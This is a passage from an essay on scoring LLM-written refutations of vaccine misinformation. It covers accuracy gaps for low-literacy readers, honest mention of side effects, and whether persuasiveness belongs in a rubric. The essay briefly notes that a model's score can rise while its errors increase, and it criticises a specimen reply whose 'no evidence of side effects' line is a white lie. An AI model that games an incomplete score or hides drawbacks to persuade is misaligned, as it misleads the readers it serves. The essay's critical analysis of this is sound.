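| Llama 8B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Llama 1B | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

All three models were least accurate when writing for readers with low literacy. The test set had only about 88 posts, so the accuracy gap between Qwen's easiest-to-read and hardest-to-read replies is about seven posts, but all three models are unlikely to show the same pattern by chance. If the pattern is real, readers with low literacy are getting the most mistakes, and they are also the least able to spot them.

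Low-literacy replies seem to be less accurate because writing simply is difficult, not because of the reward. Before any of this training, Qwen's low-literacy replies were correct 71% of the time and its high-literacy replies 89%. The full system narrowed that gap and raised Qwen's average accuracy from 0.83 to 0.90. Writing simply may be difficult because the easiest way to shorten a sentence is to drop a condition or a distinction.

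One of the researchers' examples of a simple reply describes a vaccine as made from "a tiny, weak part of the virus that cannot make you sick". The description is wrong if it was an mRNA vaccine, because those carry instructions for making a viral protein instead of containing part of the virus. "Cannot make you sick" also doesn't distinguish catching the disease from feeling ill for a day. An LLM judge might count harmless simplifications as errors, so some of the gap may not matter to readers, though this simplification probably would.

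Plain language doesn't have to be vague. Here is a simple reply about the flu shot that keeps the distinction:

> The shot contains no live virus, so it can't infect you with flu. It may make you feel feverish for a day or two.

The reply's Flesch score is about 92, well inside the range for readers with low literacy. The second sentence adds eleven words, all of them common. It's better to make a reply slightly longer than to leave out the part that stops it from misleading readers.

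### Admitting side effects

A writer might defend sentence 5 of the specimen, "There is no evidence of side effects", as a white lie. If more people accept a vaccine when they hear nothing bad about it, openness about side effects could lead to deaths.

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 people in the United States and Denmark. The experiments compared vague messages about a vaccine with open ones that described either good or bad features. Being open about bad features made people less willing to have the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance either, and it led to less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

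Some of that lost acceptance may be reasonable. A person who learns that a vaccine has more drawbacks than she thought should become a little less keen on it, and a reply that prevents this by hiding the drawbacks misleads her.

The drawback may also be smaller when a message gives the benefits alongside the harms. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared a persuasive message about COVID-19 vaccines with a balanced one that covered risks, benefits and uncertainties. British readers of the two messages did not differ in their intention to get vaccinated. Overall they found both about equally trustworthy, but people who started out neutral or negative about the vaccines, whom a refutation most needs to reach, trusted the balanced one more.

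Leaving out side effects achieves even less with the flu shot, because many readers will have had a sore arm or a mild fever themselves. Lu and colleagues found that ChatGPT acknowledged users' experiences of this kind in about half of its flu conversations. A reader who sees sentence 5 and then feels feverish the next day has a reason to doubt the rest of the reply, including the correct statement that the vaccine contains no live virus.

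### Should persuasiveness be a criterion?

One view is that meeting the criteria should help correct false beliefs, because that is why people write refutations. Suppose two replies are equally accurate, but one changes the minds of 30 readers in 100 and the other changes 10. Ignoring that difference would leave 20 more readers in every 100 misinformed, for no benefit. A rubric that never considers readers' reactions might also favour long, careful replies that hardly anyone finishes.

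The opposite view is that persuasiveness is unrelated to truth. A false refutation of a true claim can be very persuasive, and giving it a high score for that would reward the harm it does. Developers also tend to train systems on whatever they measure, and Gemma's results show that a score can rise while errors increase if it leaves out accuracy. The score would also depend on the audience, since the same reply would score lower among people who distrust vaccines.

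A third option is to measure whether readers end up with accurate beliefs, whichever way that moves their intentions. Suppose 100 people read a version of the specimen that denies side effects, and another 100 read a version that admits them:

| Readers who... | Denies side effects | Admits side effects |
|---|---|---|
| intend to have the shot | 64 | 60 |
| know that it can't infect them with flu | 70 | 75 |
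| know that they may feel feverish afterwards | 15 | 80 |

These numbers are invented, but results like them are quite possible. A researcher who scored the replies on intentions would choose the first, and one who scored them on accurate beliefs would choose the second. The second researcher is applying the non-misleading criterion, which already covers the part of persuasion a refutation should aim for.

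Some readers understand a reply but still reject it. Their reaction is worth measuring because it may show that a different source, or a reply that addresses another worry, would persuade them. But it should be used only to choose between replies that already meet the criteria, including accuracy.

Developers may lose little by leaving persuasion out of a chatbot's instructions. In *Just the Facts*, the model instructed to inform rather than persuade did about as well as the one instructed to persuade.
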